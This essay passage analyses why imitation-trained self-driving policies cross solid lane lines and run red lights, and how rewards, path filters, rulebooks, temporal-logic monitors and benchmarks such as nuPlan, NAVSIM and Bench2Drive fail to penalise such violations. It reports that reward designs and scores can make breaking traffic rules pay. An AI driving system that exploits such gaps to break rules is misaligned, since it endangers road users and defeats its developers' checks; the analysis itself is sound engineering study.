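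If the car keeps looking for a gap for another 50 m beside the solid line, it gains 18 seconds and a 36% chance of finding one. A policy that ignored the line would therefore cross it within those 50 m on about 15% of approaches if it started looking 100 m before the line began, but on only about 2% if it started 300 m before. Starting earlier reduces violations without teaching the policy anything about solid lines, so a low violation rate does not prove that the policy has learned the rule.

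The weakest assumption here is that gaps open on their own. When two lanes move at the same speed, the same vehicles stay side by side, and a gap may open only if somebody makes room. Merging guidance published by the National Academies describes how drivers on the main road and drivers joining it both look for gaps and adjust their speed.

Some drivers move into another lane without waiting for the driver there to yield. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the safety and efficiency impacts of forced lane change*, extracted 15,810 lane changes from drone videos of three merging sections in China and looked for those in which the car changing lanes was already partly alongside the car that would end up behind it. In their example, the driver behind refuses to yield for about three seconds and tries to close the gap, then brakes to avoid a sideswipe, and the other car completes its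 move. Such forced changes carried a significantly higher crash risk than normal ones. Chen and colleagues could predict forced changes with 81% accuracy from factors such as vehicle spacing and relative speed, and with 91% accuracy after adding the movement of the vehicle ahead in the original lane.

A driving policy that accepts only gaps that are already large enough will reach the solid line before finding one more often than human drivers do. If the policy learns to force its way in as they do, it will cross fewer solid lines but make more of the lane changes that lead to sideswipes.

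*DRNet* (2023) is a reinforcement learning method for changing lanes. Its developers compared its decisions with those of human drivers at 200 moments recorded on two US freeways, both in congestion and as it built up. Half of the moments were lane changes. Where the method and the drivers disagreed, the developers judged that it took openings a conservative driver would leave but drove more safely than an aggressive one. This kind of comparison measures how closely the method matches human timing, so predicting an illegal lane change would count as correct if the human driver had made one.

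### What waiting costs

Suppose the lane beside the exit queue flows at 40 km/h until the car slows down to look for a gap. If the car starts looking at 100 m instead of 300 m, it covers 200 m in 18 seconds instead of 72, saving 54 seconds. But its chance of finding no gap rises by 34 percentage points, from 7% to 41%. If missing the exit adds ten minutes, the higher risk adds an average of 3.4 minutes, which outweighs the 54 seconds saved. Starting late saves time on average only if the detour takes less than about two minutes and 40 seconds.

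That calculation assumes the car does not cross the solid line. If it does cross, it can nearly always make the exit, so it gains the 54 seconds with almost no risk of missing it. Training that favours progress therefore encourages the car both to move over late and to cross the line. Penalising only the crossing should also make the car move over earlier, provided training covers enough of the approach for the policy to learn that moving over late leads to crossing.

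Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, built software that checks vehicles against Chinese traffic law and ran it on drone recordings. They concluded from one signal-controlled intersection that human drivers comply more when a violation is dangerous or heavily punished, noting that China treats running a yellow light much more leniently than running a red one. One intersection is weak evidence for a general pattern. If the pattern does hold, drivers probably comply poorly with solid lines in slow traffic, because crossing one at low speed seldom causes a crash and police seldom see it.

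### How often people cross solid lines

The most useful baseline for human drivers comes from a Texas study, *Intermediate Access to Buffer-Separated Managed Lanes* (Fitzpatrick, Brewer and Park, 2007). It examined toll and carpool lanes separated from ordinary lanes by solid white markings, where drivers may enter or leave only at openings. The researchers filmed five openings and recorded about 8,400 vehicles moving into or out of these lanes. About 9% crossed the solid markings before or after the opening.

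Compliance was better at an opening 1,500 feet (457 m) long than at openings of 1,160 feet (354 m). The gap calculation would predict this, though other differences between the sites could also explain it. At one site, the opening was very close to an entrance ramp, and drivers from the ramp tried to cross several lanes at once to reach it.

The 9% is a share of vehicles that changed lanes, so the share of all passing traffic was lower. The figure is also two decades old and comes from toll and carpool lanes, where drivers have different reasons to cross the markings than at an ordinary exit. Still, it's high enough to matter for imitation learning. The rate could be above half for some combinations of queue, gap and route, as in the earlier exit example.

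Some of these drivers break the rule unintentionally. *Analysis of Toll Lanes Access Violation Behavior* examines the express lanes on Interstate 405 in Washington State, where double white lines separate the toll lanes from the others. Casual users crossed the lines more often than frequent users, which suggests that some were confused about where they could enter. In Colorado, which uses sensors and cameras to fine drivers for crossing express-lane lines, Westword's *How to Get Out of Fines for Express Lane Violations in Colorado* lists "We were following Google Maps" among common excuses that failed. An imitation-trained policy receives no label separating such mistakes from deliberate queue-jumping, because both appear as the same path across a line.

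Some drivers take some care when they cross lane lines illegally. Xue, Lin and colleagues (2024) used video to study illegal line-crossing lane changes where vehicles come off an elevated road in China. They sorted the lane changes into six styles by speed, the length of the queue in the target lane, the available space, the speed difference and the sideways acceleration. The "rational" style was among the three most common, and the researchers did not list it among the more harmful ones. A reviewer looking for smooth and considerate driving might well approve a clip of such a driver, even though the manoeuvre was illegal.

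Several other findings could be mistaken for violation rates. In a 1973 study by Taylor and McGee, summarised by the Federal Highway Administration, crossing the painted wedge between the road and the exit ramp accounted for 69% of erratic manoeuvres by exiting drivers. This figure excludes drivers who exited normally. The Shanghai government's *Traffic violations caught on car cameras* (2017) reports that illegal lane changes made up 45% of the dashcam clips that residents sent to the police, a share that partly reflects what annoys other drivers. *Drone Data Analytics for Measuring Traffic Metrics at Intersections in High-Density Areas* (2024) documents illegal U-turns across a solid line at an intersection, but it maps where vehicles come into conflict and doesn't measure how often drivers cross the line.

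Drivers probably cross lane markings illegally more often in queues, because they have more to gain and fewer chances to change lanes legally, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. On Interstate 405, traffic conditions affected illegal entries to the toll lanes differently from illegal exits, so heavier traffic had no single effect. On congested Chinese highways, Yu and colleagues found that drivers often broke speed and following-distance rules, but broke lane-change rules less often. Their lane-change check combined several requirements, including the distance to the vehicle behind and the time spent on the line, so it gives no rate for crossing solid lines. The detailed count also came from a recording of less than five minutes and covered only the less congested side of the road.

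### Low speed hides part of the danger

A solid line often separates lanes moving at different speeds. The Colorado Department of Transportation says that entering or leaving express lanes outside the permitted zones frequently causes accidents for this reason. Within a single queue moving at 10 km/h the risk is lower, because a car can stop almost at once and any contact with another car will probably only dent metal.

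Suppose a car pulls out of a 10 km/h queue into a lane moving at 60 km/h, with another vehicle 40 m behind in that lane. The vehicle behind closes at 50 km/h and would reach the car in 2.9 seconds unless its driver braked. In the congested highway data that Yu and colleagues analysed, most cars changing lanes overlapped the line for 1.5 to 3 seconds, so the car would barely have finished crossing by then. A car that slows to 10 km/h in the faster lane to look for a gap in an exit queue creates the same speed difference with the traffic behind it, even before it crosses the line.

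Shi, Zhao and colleagues studied this from the position of the car behind in *Construction Test Set and Risk Assessment of Cut-in Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*. They used 64 cases of one vehicle cutting in front of another on congested Chinese highways to generate 1,000 test cases for an automated car. Only 5.3% were risky, and relative speed was the decisive factor. A cut-in became high-risk when the other vehicle was 23% slower than the automated car. In the example above, the car leaving the queue is 83% slower than the traffic it joins.

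The 5.3% comes from constructed tests and does not measure how often cut-ins are dangerous on real roads. But if most cut-ins are harmless, a policy trained on them has few examples of crossings that end badly. It may learn that crossing at low speed is safe without learning to check how fast the other lane is moving.

### When crossing is the right thing to do

A car may need to cross a solid line when something blocks its lane, so the simple fix of forbidding all such crossings would cause problems. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) used drone footage of a busy merging section in Nanjing, filmed on working-day mornings for a year because crashes are too rare to catch otherwise. In one example, a rear-end crash blocked a lane and every vehicle behind it had to move to another. Where the damaged cars stood near the edge of a lane, drivers squeezed past slowly without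 a full lane change. If the line beside the damaged cars were solid, a car under an absolute ban would have to wait for a tow truck, holding up all the traffic behind it.

At roadworks, cones or temporary lines may lead traffic across the permanent markings, so that the old solid line is still visible but no longer shows where to drive. A worker or police officer may also wave cars across a line, and drivers may need to put their wheels over one to let an emergency vehicle through. In each case, other road users expect the car to cross, and staying in lane could be more dangerous or obstructive than crossing.

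Congestion can also make other rules impossible to follow strictly. Yu and colleagues show a car travelling at 58 km/h in a lane with a minimum speed of 110 km/h. In a traffic jam, a planner that treated the minimum speed as absolute would have no legal option, because driving faster would mean hitting the car ahead. Yu and colleagues propose a module that checks the surroundings and cancels violations of non-mandatory rules, so that the decision-making software is not given an unsolvable problem.

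Recognising when an exception applies is difficult. A broken-down lorry and the last lorry in a queue are both stationary vehicles in the car's lane, but only the broken-down one justifies going around. The best clue is often whether traffic further ahead is moving, but the lorry may hide that traffic from the cameras. If the software mistakes a queue for a blockage, the car crosses a solid line to jump the queue, and if it makes the opposite mistake, the car waits indefinitely behind a parked vehicle.

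People who judge these cases afterwards also need to know why the car crossed the line. According to Westword, Colorado drivers who contested their fines by saying they were forced into the express lane succeeded about 19% of the time. Being about to miss an exit is a much weaker excuse, because the driver can still continue legally.

Even the basic rule on crossing a solid line is sometimes disputed. In *Early merging traffic laws*, Dahl discusses drivers in Washington State who leave an on-ramp early by crossing the solid line beside it. Under the federal manual, a wider line indicates greater emphasis, and Dahl quotes a judge who took this to mean that "Crossing a wide solid line is prohibited."

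### The missing congestion data

Measuring how often a partially automated car breaks this rule in queues requires data on how many times it had to change lanes near a solid line, how often it crossed the line, and how dense the traffic was. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet studies do not control for traffic density, congestion or merges in heavy traffic. The studies separate motorways from city streets, but they group motorway driving at rush hour with motorway driving at dawn.

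Driver choice distorts the comparison further. In North America in 2025, motorways accounted for 63% of the miles driven with FSD but 46% of those driven manually in Teslas with active safety features. If owners also tend to switch FSD off in difficult queues, the fleet data will contain too few of these cases, though it will contain more if they switch it on to avoid the tedium. Tesla accepts that this kind of selection could affect its results.

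Tesla's lane-change figures cover collisions and near-misses, not violations. Across 214 million lane changes away from motorways, it reports 95% fewer minor collisions and 79% fewer emergency braking events with FSD than with manual driving in Teslas with active safety features. Its fixed-route tests in Europe give it more control over conditions, and it breaks the results down by weather and time of day. The time categories it names are day, night and twilight, so rush hour and a quiet afternoon can fall into the same one.

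Owners' posts illustrate such violations but don't show how common they are. In the forum thread *FSD crosses full white solid line*, started by kdn, a Cybertruck owner from Ohio describes his car crossing a solid line at the end of an on-ramp instead of waiting for the broken line. He had not seen it do this before and wanted the behavior to stop. Another owner replied that crossing a solid white line is not illegal. A third described driving through a roadworks zone where nobody was working. His car crossed a solid line from a lane moving at about 40 mph into one moving at 80 mph, and he was glad because he had been about to take over and do the same.

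## Adding explicit rules, and relaxing them on purpose

A driving policy that imitates people crosses solid lines roughly where people do, so engineers who want it to comply better have to add the rule explicitly. They can build the rule into the reward for reinforcement learning, use it to reject candidate paths, rank it against other rules in a rulebook, or write it in temporal logic and check it during the drive. Each method lets engineers allow exceptions, and Tesla has allowed some that break the law.

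### One rule, written formally

Take the rule "do not cross a solid line unless the lane is blocked". At any moment, three statements about the scene are either true or false:

- S: the line beside the car is solid.
- C: at least one wheel is on or over the line.
- B: something blocks the car's lane ahead.

The rule is then

G (S ∧ C → B)

where G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The car breaks the rule whenever S and C are true and B is false.

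The formula is short because it leaves out the hard part, which is deciding whether S and B are true. The line may be worn, or the car ahead may hide it. Engineers could define a lane as blocked once the vehicle ahead has stood still for 60 seconds, but a lane of cars waiting at a long red light would also meet that definition. The rule also doesn't cover traffic in the next lane, so it has to be paired with a rule against collisions.

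Engineers have to add a lane-line detector or a map to a car with an end-to-end system to check a rule about solid lines on the road. Training in simulation is easier because the simulator already has the positions of those lines.

### A penalty is a price

In reinforcement learning, engineers can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the car breaks the rule. Training then favors crossing the line when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. In a hypothetical example, the reward is the number of minutes saved, making the exit saves 10 minutes, and the penalty for crossing a solid line is 15. If the policy assigns probability q to the line being solid, the expected penalty is 15q, so crossing has the higher expected reward whenever q is below two-thirds. At q = 1, staying in the lane is better. If making the exit saves 20 minutes instead, crossing is better even at q = 1.

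Raising the penalty to 100 fixes most of this. With 10 minutes at stake, the policy crosses only if the chance of a solid line is below 10%. But it also gives up legal lane changes where dirt on a broken line raises that chance above 10%.

A simulator can base the penalty for crossing a line on the true marking, so the policy can learn how much to rely on a poor view, provided the simulated views are as poor as real ones. After training, nothing checks whether the policy follows the rule, so if it mistakes a solid line for a broken one, it crosses it.

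In *DriveZero*, Xiaomi's driving system, the reward for reaching a goal can outweigh the penalty for crossing a lane line. The policy earns 0.5 once for reaching a goal point. At each step it also earns up to 1/110, scaled by the product of six scores between 0 and 1 for lane crossing, centring, kerbs, comfort, time to collision and speeding. A zero for lane crossing therefore removes all of that step's driving-quality reward. At five steps per second, the policy loses at most 10/110, or about 0.09, for two seconds on a line. If crossing were the only way to reach the goal, the policy would generally earn more by crossing.

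### The traffic-light reward in DriveZero

Xiaomi tested a rule reward on red lights. The company first trains a "teacher" policy in simulated traffic built from recorded drives, then trains a second network to reproduce the teacher's paths from camera images. It tested the reward only on the teacher, which receives the colour of each light as data.

Giving the teacher the traffic-light colours raised its driving scores, but it still ran some red lights. In scenes where the recorded human had obeyed the light, its violation rate was 3.88%. Adding a traffic-light reward cut the rate to 2.03%.

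All six driving scores fell, by 1.21 to 3.14 points. The scores come from nuPlan, a benchmark that rates progress, safety, compliance and comfort from 0 to 100 but does not count red-light violations. Xiaomi used three sets of scenarios, each tested both with the surrounding traffic replaying its recorded movements and with it reacting to the car. The table also includes a run from Xiaomi's preceding experiment, which apparently used the same set-up without the reward.

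| Scenarios | Surrounding traffic | Preceding experiment, no reward | No reward | With reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 (1,118) | Replayed | 94.76 | 94.29 | 93.08 |
| Val14 (1,118) | Reacting | 93.62 | 93.19 | 91.35 |
| Test14-hard (272) | Replayed | 88.35 | 84.85 | 81.71 |
| Test14-hard (272) | Reacting | 85.70 | 85.65 | 82.96 |
| Test14-random (261) | Replayed | 95.21 | 93.79 | 92.36 |
| Test14-random (261) | Reacting | 93.89 | 93.09 | 91.79 |

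A plausible reason for the drop is that waiting at red lights reduces progress, while the benchmark gives no credit for obeying them. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two runs without the reward differ by 3.5 points on one test, more than any of the drops. The direction is more certain, since the policy with the reward scored lowest on all six tests.

The reward roughly halved red-light violations but did not forbid them. Poor vision is unlikely to explain the violations that remained, because the simulator supplied the traffic-light colours. Xiaomi then left the reward out of the final teacher's training, and reports red-light violations only as a separate measurement. A developer who chose between versions by their nuPlan score alone would also have dropped the reward.

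### Rewarding compliance with the UK Highway Code

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) tested rewards for three other rules. Their policy takes a camera image and a text description of the car's state, and outputs steering and throttle. It first learned to imitate a rule-based driving program from about 20,000 images recorded in the CARLA simulator.

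In the second stage, the policy proposed four actions for each image. Software projected where each action would take the car a moment later and checked the result against rules based on the Highway Code. The rules covered driving at a speed that suits the conditions, keeping a safe distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Each action scored +1 for every applicable rule it met and −1 for every one it didn't. The reward was the average of these scores plus a small bonus for compliance, minus the squared difference between the action and the demonstrator's.

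The researchers tested the policy on about 3,600 images it had not seen, using three variants of the learning algorithm. With the best variant, overall compliance rose from 92.9% after imitation alone to 97.6%. The gains varied widely by rule:

| Rule | After imitation alone | After rule-guided training |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Safe following distance | 75% to 87%, depending on conditions | About 2 to 4 points higher |
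| Giving way | 0% | 86% to 100%, depending on the variant |

Dagda and colleagues attribute the icy-road failures to demonstrations that did not comply with the rules either. They think following distance improved so little because the right gap keeps changing with traffic and the road.

The icy-road result is uncertain because some of the "icy" roads may have been mislabelled wet roads. The study describes its simulated weather as clear and rainy, and a separate vision-language model labelled the road surface from the images. Both the training reward and the test used the same kind of label, so a labelling error would not show up as a failure. A lane-marking rule would have the same weakness if one faulty detector supplied both the reward and the test result.

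It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the rules. The policy imitated poorly after the first stage, with an average throttle error of 47%. The best variant reduced that error to 19%, and better imitation may explain part of the gain in compliance. When the researchers removed the giving-way rule from the reward, violations of that rule rose from 0% to 6.1%. But they also rose to 5.4% when the speed rule was removed instead, and to 4.4% when the distance rule was. This fits poorly with the study's conclusion that each rule mainly affects the behaviour it covers.

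The most compliant variant also braked more often on straight stretches, 38.7% of the time compared with about 30% for the other two. The reward didn't measure whether the car completed its trip, and the test used stored images instead of a moving car, so neither would have shown a loss of progress like the one Xiaomi may have seen.

### Rejecting illegal paths

A filter works during the drive. Xiaomi's camera-based planner proposes 64 paths, and a learned scorer picks the best based on predicted qualities such as collision avoidance, progress and comfort. A filter could first delete every path on which S and C are true and B is false, so the scorer could not pick an illegal path however much time it saved. Xiaomi does not describe using such a filter for lane lines.

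The filter may delete every path. For example, a policy trained on human driving might generate 64 slightly different paths near a missed exit, all of which cross the line. The car then needs a fallback, such as staying in its lane and slowing down, which can also be dangerous in moving traffic.

A filter also doesn't make the car start looking for a gap earlier. In the previous section's example, a car that began looking 100 m before the solid line would still reach the line without finding a gap 41% of the time, and would then have to miss the exit or stop. If engineers also ran the filter during reinforcement learning, training would include those missed exits, and the policy could learn to move over sooner.

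Suppose the lane-line detector mistakes 5% of solid lines for broken ones. Without the filter, the example policy crossed the solid line on about 15% of approaches, so the filter would reduce this to about 0.75%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the queues that make the policy more likely to cross also hide the line. The errors would also tend to recur at the same worn lines. If the detector mistook a broken line for a solid one, the filter would stop the car from making a legal lane change.

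### Ranking the rules

A *rulebook* gives a car's driving rules an order of priority, which determines which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by Aptiv, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it. In the simplest version, the car compares its options on the top rule first and considers the next rule only to break a tie.

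Suppose a car's rules are ranked in this order: avoid collisions, stay behind solid lines, make progress. A car behind a broken-down lorry would wait as long as the lorry stayed there, because no delay could justify crossing the line. If making progress ranked above staying behind the line, the car would go around the lorry, but it would also cross the line to jump every queue. Reordering these three rules cannot make the car cross the line for a broken-down lorry but not for a queue.

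The rulebook needs another rule that distinguishes the two cases, such as "do not wait behind an obstruction for more than 30 seconds", ranked just below collisions. The car behind the lorry might then have these options:

| Option | Collision risk | Waiting beyond 30 seconds | Distance over the solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a tow truck | None | 570 s | 0 m |
| Pull out in front of an approaching car | High | 0 s | 20 m |
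| Let that car pass, then pull out | None | 5 s | 20 m |

The collision rule eliminates pulling out in front of the approaching car. The waiting rule then favours letting that car pass and then pulling out, rather than waiting for the tow truck. In an ordinary queue there is no obstruction, so the waiting rule is satisfied and the solid-line rule keeps the car in its lane.

If the car mistakes a queue for an obstruction, crossing the line becomes the better choice under the rulebook. Strict ranking also doesn't weigh the size of one violation against another. Touching a solid line by a centimetre counts as worse than an hour's delay if the line rule ranks higher, and a tiny error in the estimated collision risk can override every rule below it. Engineers can ignore differences below some threshold, but they then have to choose that threshold, much as they would choose the size of a penalty.

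*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) builds a rulebook into the reward so that a policy can learn when to make a controlled exception. It reports high completion rates in complex scenarios, but completing a scenario does not prove that the policy broke rules only when it needed to. Proving that would require testing it in matching scenarios without a blockage, where the car should stay behind the line.

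### Checking rules during the drive

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about time. It has operators such as G, for "at every moment", and F, for "at some later moment", and engineers can attach time limits to them. It is useful for rules about the order of events, such as the rule that a car must stop at a stop sign before entering the junction. A filter that checks only the next few seconds can't distinguish a car that has already stopped from one that is rolling slowly through. A run-time monitor records what the car has done and checks the rule's formula against that record and the planned path.

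One version, signal temporal logic, computes whether a path satisfies a rule and by what margin. For the solid-line rule, the margin can be the smallest distance between the wheels and the line while the line is solid and the lane is clear, with negative values once a wheel is over the line. In the earlier example, the human drives 20 cm inside a solid line. The path 30 cm further left has a margin of −10 cm and the path 30 cm further right has a margin of +50 cm, so the monitor distinguishes two paths that had the same training loss.

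If the planned path fails the check, the car can choose another path or warn the driver. A warning would be useful because the car otherwise gives no sign that a lane change is illegal. But if the monitor and the policy both rely on the same misread image, the illegal crossing will pass the check. A map would give the monitor a second source of information. Engineers could also have the car warn the driver whenever its reading of a line is uncertain, but in heavy traffic those warnings might be so frequent that drivers would ignore them.

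Some traffic rules are hard to encode this way because nobody has defined them precisely enough. The Tartu researchers, for example, had no general procedure for deciding whether a car had yielded. A monitor for that rule would enforce its programmers' interpretation of yielding, which a court might not share.

### The rolling-stop function

An exception such as "unless the lane is blocked" keeps a rule from causing harm, whereas Tesla's rolling-stop function made an exception for convenience. It let cars using FSD Beta drive through all-way stops, where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. According to Hill (2022), the function worked only when seven conditions were met.

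Tesla released the function on 20 October 2020. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla met with the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January it decided on a recall to disable the function through a software update. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries, and Insurance Journal (2022) quotes Musk as saying "there were no safety issues" with the function.

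Musk's claim has some basis, since a car creeping through a junction endangers nobody if the junction really is empty, but the car can be wrong about that. A full stop gives both the car and the driver time to look again, which matters most when they missed a cyclist the first time. The absence of crashes among a limited group of early users is weak evidence that the function was safe.

Tesla could switch off rolling stops because they were a separate function, but a habit that a network has learned from human driving can't be switched off in this way. Incomplete stops also continued after Tesla disabled the function. Fortune (2023) lists them among the faults behind the recall of all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta a year later. By then NHTSA was also concerned about cars that drove straight on from turn-only lanes.

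FSD was still relatively weak at stop signs in Tesla's 2025 European route tests. It passed 92.9% of 2,707 stop-sign tests, compared with 99.2% of intersection tests. A test counted as failed if the safety driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or legal, so some failures may not have been incomplete stops.

### Speed profiles and speed cameras

Speeding is an exception that Tesla leaves partly to the driver, who chooses among the speeds Tesla offers. Drivers can select a speed profile, and the car drives more assertively in the faster ones. Tesla has also offered a speed offset, which changes the rule from "do not exceed the limit" to "do not exceed the limit by more than the chosen amount".

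Version 15, which began rolling out in November 2026, also ties the profiles to driver monitoring. The release notes that Teslarati published include the phrase "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles". Combining faster driving with less strict monitoring is strange, because a faster car leaves the driver less time to correct it. A car travels 36 m every second at 130 km/h, compared with 28 m at 100 km/h.

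The same version can slow down when it detects a speed camera. The driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. After two cancellations at the same camera, the car saves the location and stops slowing down there unless the driver deletes the location from a list in the settings.

The function is mainly useful when the car is speeding, since a car already at the limit would have little reason to slow for a camera. It makes compliance depend on the chance of a fine, though it may still improve safety where authorities have put cameras at dangerous spots. Saving locations also has a legitimate use, such as when the car keeps reacting to a camera that faces another road. But a driver who dislikes slowing down can create a permanent exception with two presses of the pedal, and the car cannot distinguish these cases from the presses alone.

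### Exceeding the detected limit in Europe

Tesla is seeking five exemptions from UN Regulation 171, including one that would let FSD exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic. When the car detects a limit of 80 km/h, driving at 110 is legal if the actual limit is 120 but a violation if the detected limit is correct.

The 708 samples that Tesla offers in support do not distinguish between these cases. They come from its European engineering fleet, on motorway-type roads and city streets. Tesla selected moments when FSD had raised its maximum speed above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction. It then dropped the samples below 25 km/h, leaving 680. The car was slightly faster than the median speed of surrounding vehicles in 12 of these, and never faster than the fastest vehicle.

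Tesla sampled only moments when the car was over the detected limit, so the samples can't show how often FSD speeds. The test also partly guarantees its own result, because a car following another vehicle cannot drive faster than it for long, and a single vehicle was enough to count as surrounding traffic. If that vehicle was speeding, FSD could speed just as much and still pass. Tesla concludes that the function corrects wrongly detected limits without excessive speeding, but it would have to compare the car's speed with the true limit to support this.

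### Is it safer to keep up with traffic?

Tesla argues that a car driving much more slowly than the vehicles around it creates a risk of its own. The reasoning is sound, though limited. Suppose motorway traffic moves at 120 km/h with 10 vehicles per kilometre, and one car drives at 100 km/h. The others approach it at 20 km/h, so 200 catch up with it every hour, or one every 18 seconds, and each has to change lanes or brake. If the car drove at 115 km/h, only 50 an hour would catch up with it.

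But speed differences between cars are only one source of danger. On a city street, a car may have to stop for a pedestrian, and its stopping distance depends on its own speed. With a reaction time of one second and hard braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 26 m. After the same distance, a car travelling at 60 km/h is still moving at about 41 km/h, even if it was matching the speed of the traffic around it.

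A car that matches speeding traffic also affects other drivers. It gives the next driver one more speeding car to follow, and on a single-lane road it doesn't slow everyone behind it as a car keeping to the limit would. One car makes little difference, but the same software may run in a large share of the cars on a road.

The case for keeping up with traffic is therefore strongest on motorways, especially where the car has misread the limit. An exemption could be restricted to those situations, for example by requiring a map to confirm that the true limit is higher. The case is much weaker on city streets, which Tesla's samples include. The study has no crash data to settle the question for either kind of road. If common practice were enough to justify a violation, a car would also be allowed to cross a solid white line wherever most drivers do.

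## Measuring rule compliance in simulation

Engineers usually test in simulation whether a penalty or filter has made a driving policy follow traffic rules better, because they can repeat the same situation many times without endangering anyone. The result depends on whether the policy controls the simulated car during the test and on which traffic rules the score includes. Four common scores leave out several rules, and none has a term for solid lines.

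### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an *open-loop* test, the policy plans a path from a recorded scene, and software compares that path with the one the human driver took. The recorded car then continues along the human's path, whatever the policy planned. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator carries out the plan and gives the policy the resulting scene, so each decision affects the next.

Suppose a human driver moved into an exit lane 300 m before a solid line began, while the policy would wait until the last 50 m. An open-loop test registers a deviation at 300 m, but the car still follows the human's recorded drive. A few seconds later it is in the exit lane, and the policy only has to plan how to continue from there. In a closed-loop test, the policy controls the car and reaches the solid line in the wrong lane, so the engineers can see whether it crosses the line, stops or misses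 the exit.

Comparing paths can even reward a violation, as the imitation loss does, because a policy that plans the same illegal crossing as the human gets a perfect score. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, argue that open-loop benchmarks make violations unobservable by design. This is true of tests that only measure the distance from the human's path. Engineers can add a rule check to an open-loop test, as Qualcomm did when it counted planned paths that crossed a stop line at a red light. However, the check catches only violations already in the plan.

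The two kinds of test can also rank policies in opposite orders. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) introduced the nuPlan benchmark in *Towards learning-based planning*. The benchmark, which Xiaomi used in its traffic-light experiment, includes 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They compared a policy trained by imitation with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the car ahead. On a scale from 0 to 1, the imitation policy scored 0.90 in the open-loop test and the IDM planner scored 0.30. In closed-loop tests, the imitation policy scored 0.68 when the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements and 0.67 when the traffic reacted to the car, while the IDM planner scored 0.73 and 0.76. The reacting vehicles also used an IDM, which may have favoured the IDM planner, but that planner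 scored higher with replayed traffic too.

### The scoring formulas

nuPlan's closed-loop score for one scenario multiplies several pass-or-fail checks by a weighted average:

nuPlan = N × A × D × M × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C) / 16

N stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, A for staying in the drivable area, D for keeping out of oncoming lanes and M for making some progress. If any of these is 0, the whole score is 0. N and D can also be 0.5. In the average, T measures the time to a possible collision, P progress along the route, S compliance with the speed limit and C comfort, each from 0 to 1. A car that gets 0 for speed-limit compliance therefore loses at most a quarter of its score.

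NAVSIM, which uses part of nuPlan's recordings, falls between the two kinds of test. The policy sees the scene once and commits to a path for four seconds. Software steers a simulated car along the path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. At 10 km/h the car covers 11 m in that time, so the test may include the crossing of a line but not the late decision that led to it. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives this formula for the first version:

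NAVSIM v1 = N × A × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

This score drops the speed limit and the direction of travel. The benchmark's developers tested 151 planners and found that it tracked nuPlan's closed-loop score better than a score based on distance from the human driver's path did. Some of that agreement is built in, since the two formulas share most of their terms. The agreement is also no evidence about rules that both formulas omit, and the developers acknowledge that neither score considers stop signs or traffic lights.

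The second version restores the direction of travel and adds traffic lights (R), lane keeping (K) and a second comfort score (E). *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula as:

NAVSIM v2 = N × A × D × R × (5T + 5P + 2K + 2C + 2E) / 16

It also adds scenes in which the car starts from a shifted or rotated position (*Driving on Registers*, 2026). These scenes test whether a policy can recover from the kind of drift that imitation learning handles badly.

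Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop benchmark with 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. It uses the driving score common to CARLA benchmarks:

Driving score = share of the route completed × p₁ × p₂ × …

Each p is a penalty factor below 1 for one recorded infraction. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate. According to *DriveDPO*, a run succeeds only if the car reaches its destination in time without any traffic violation. In practice, only violations that CARLA's checks detect count, and these checks cover red lights and stop signs but not solid lines.

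| Rule | nuPlan | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights | Not scored | Not scored | Can reduce the score to zero | Penalty |
| Stop signs | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Penalty |
| Direction of travel | Can reduce the score to zero | Not scored | Can reduce the score to zero | Penalty |
| Drivable area | Can reduce the score to zero | Can reduce the score to zero | Can reduce the score to zero | Penalty |
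| Speed limit | 4/16 of the average | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Solid lines | Not scored | Not scored | At most indirectly, through lane keeping | Not scored |

### One crossing under four formulas

Two hypothetical simulated runs past a motorway exit are identical except that one car crosses a solid white line between two lanes going the same way. Both cars score 0.9 for progress and get full marks for everything else. In a third run, the car obeys the line but has to wait for a gap, so its progress score falls to 0.6.

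| Formula | Obeys the line, progress 0.9 | Crosses the line, progress 0.9 | Obeys the line and waits, progress 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| NAVSIM v1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM v2 | 0.97 | 0.84 to 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 100% | 100% | 100%, or less if it misses the exit |

nuPlan and the first version of NAVSIM do not penalize crossing the line, so a car that crosses it to avoid waiting scores higher than one that waits. The gap can be larger in Bench2Drive, where a car that stays in its lane and misses the exit leaves the planned route and fails the run, while a car that crosses the line succeeds.

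The range for the second version of NAVSIM depends on how much of the lane-keeping score the crossing removes, but the loss is at most 2/16 of the average. A lane-keeping term that measures the car's position in its lane would penalise a legal lane change across a broken line in the same way.

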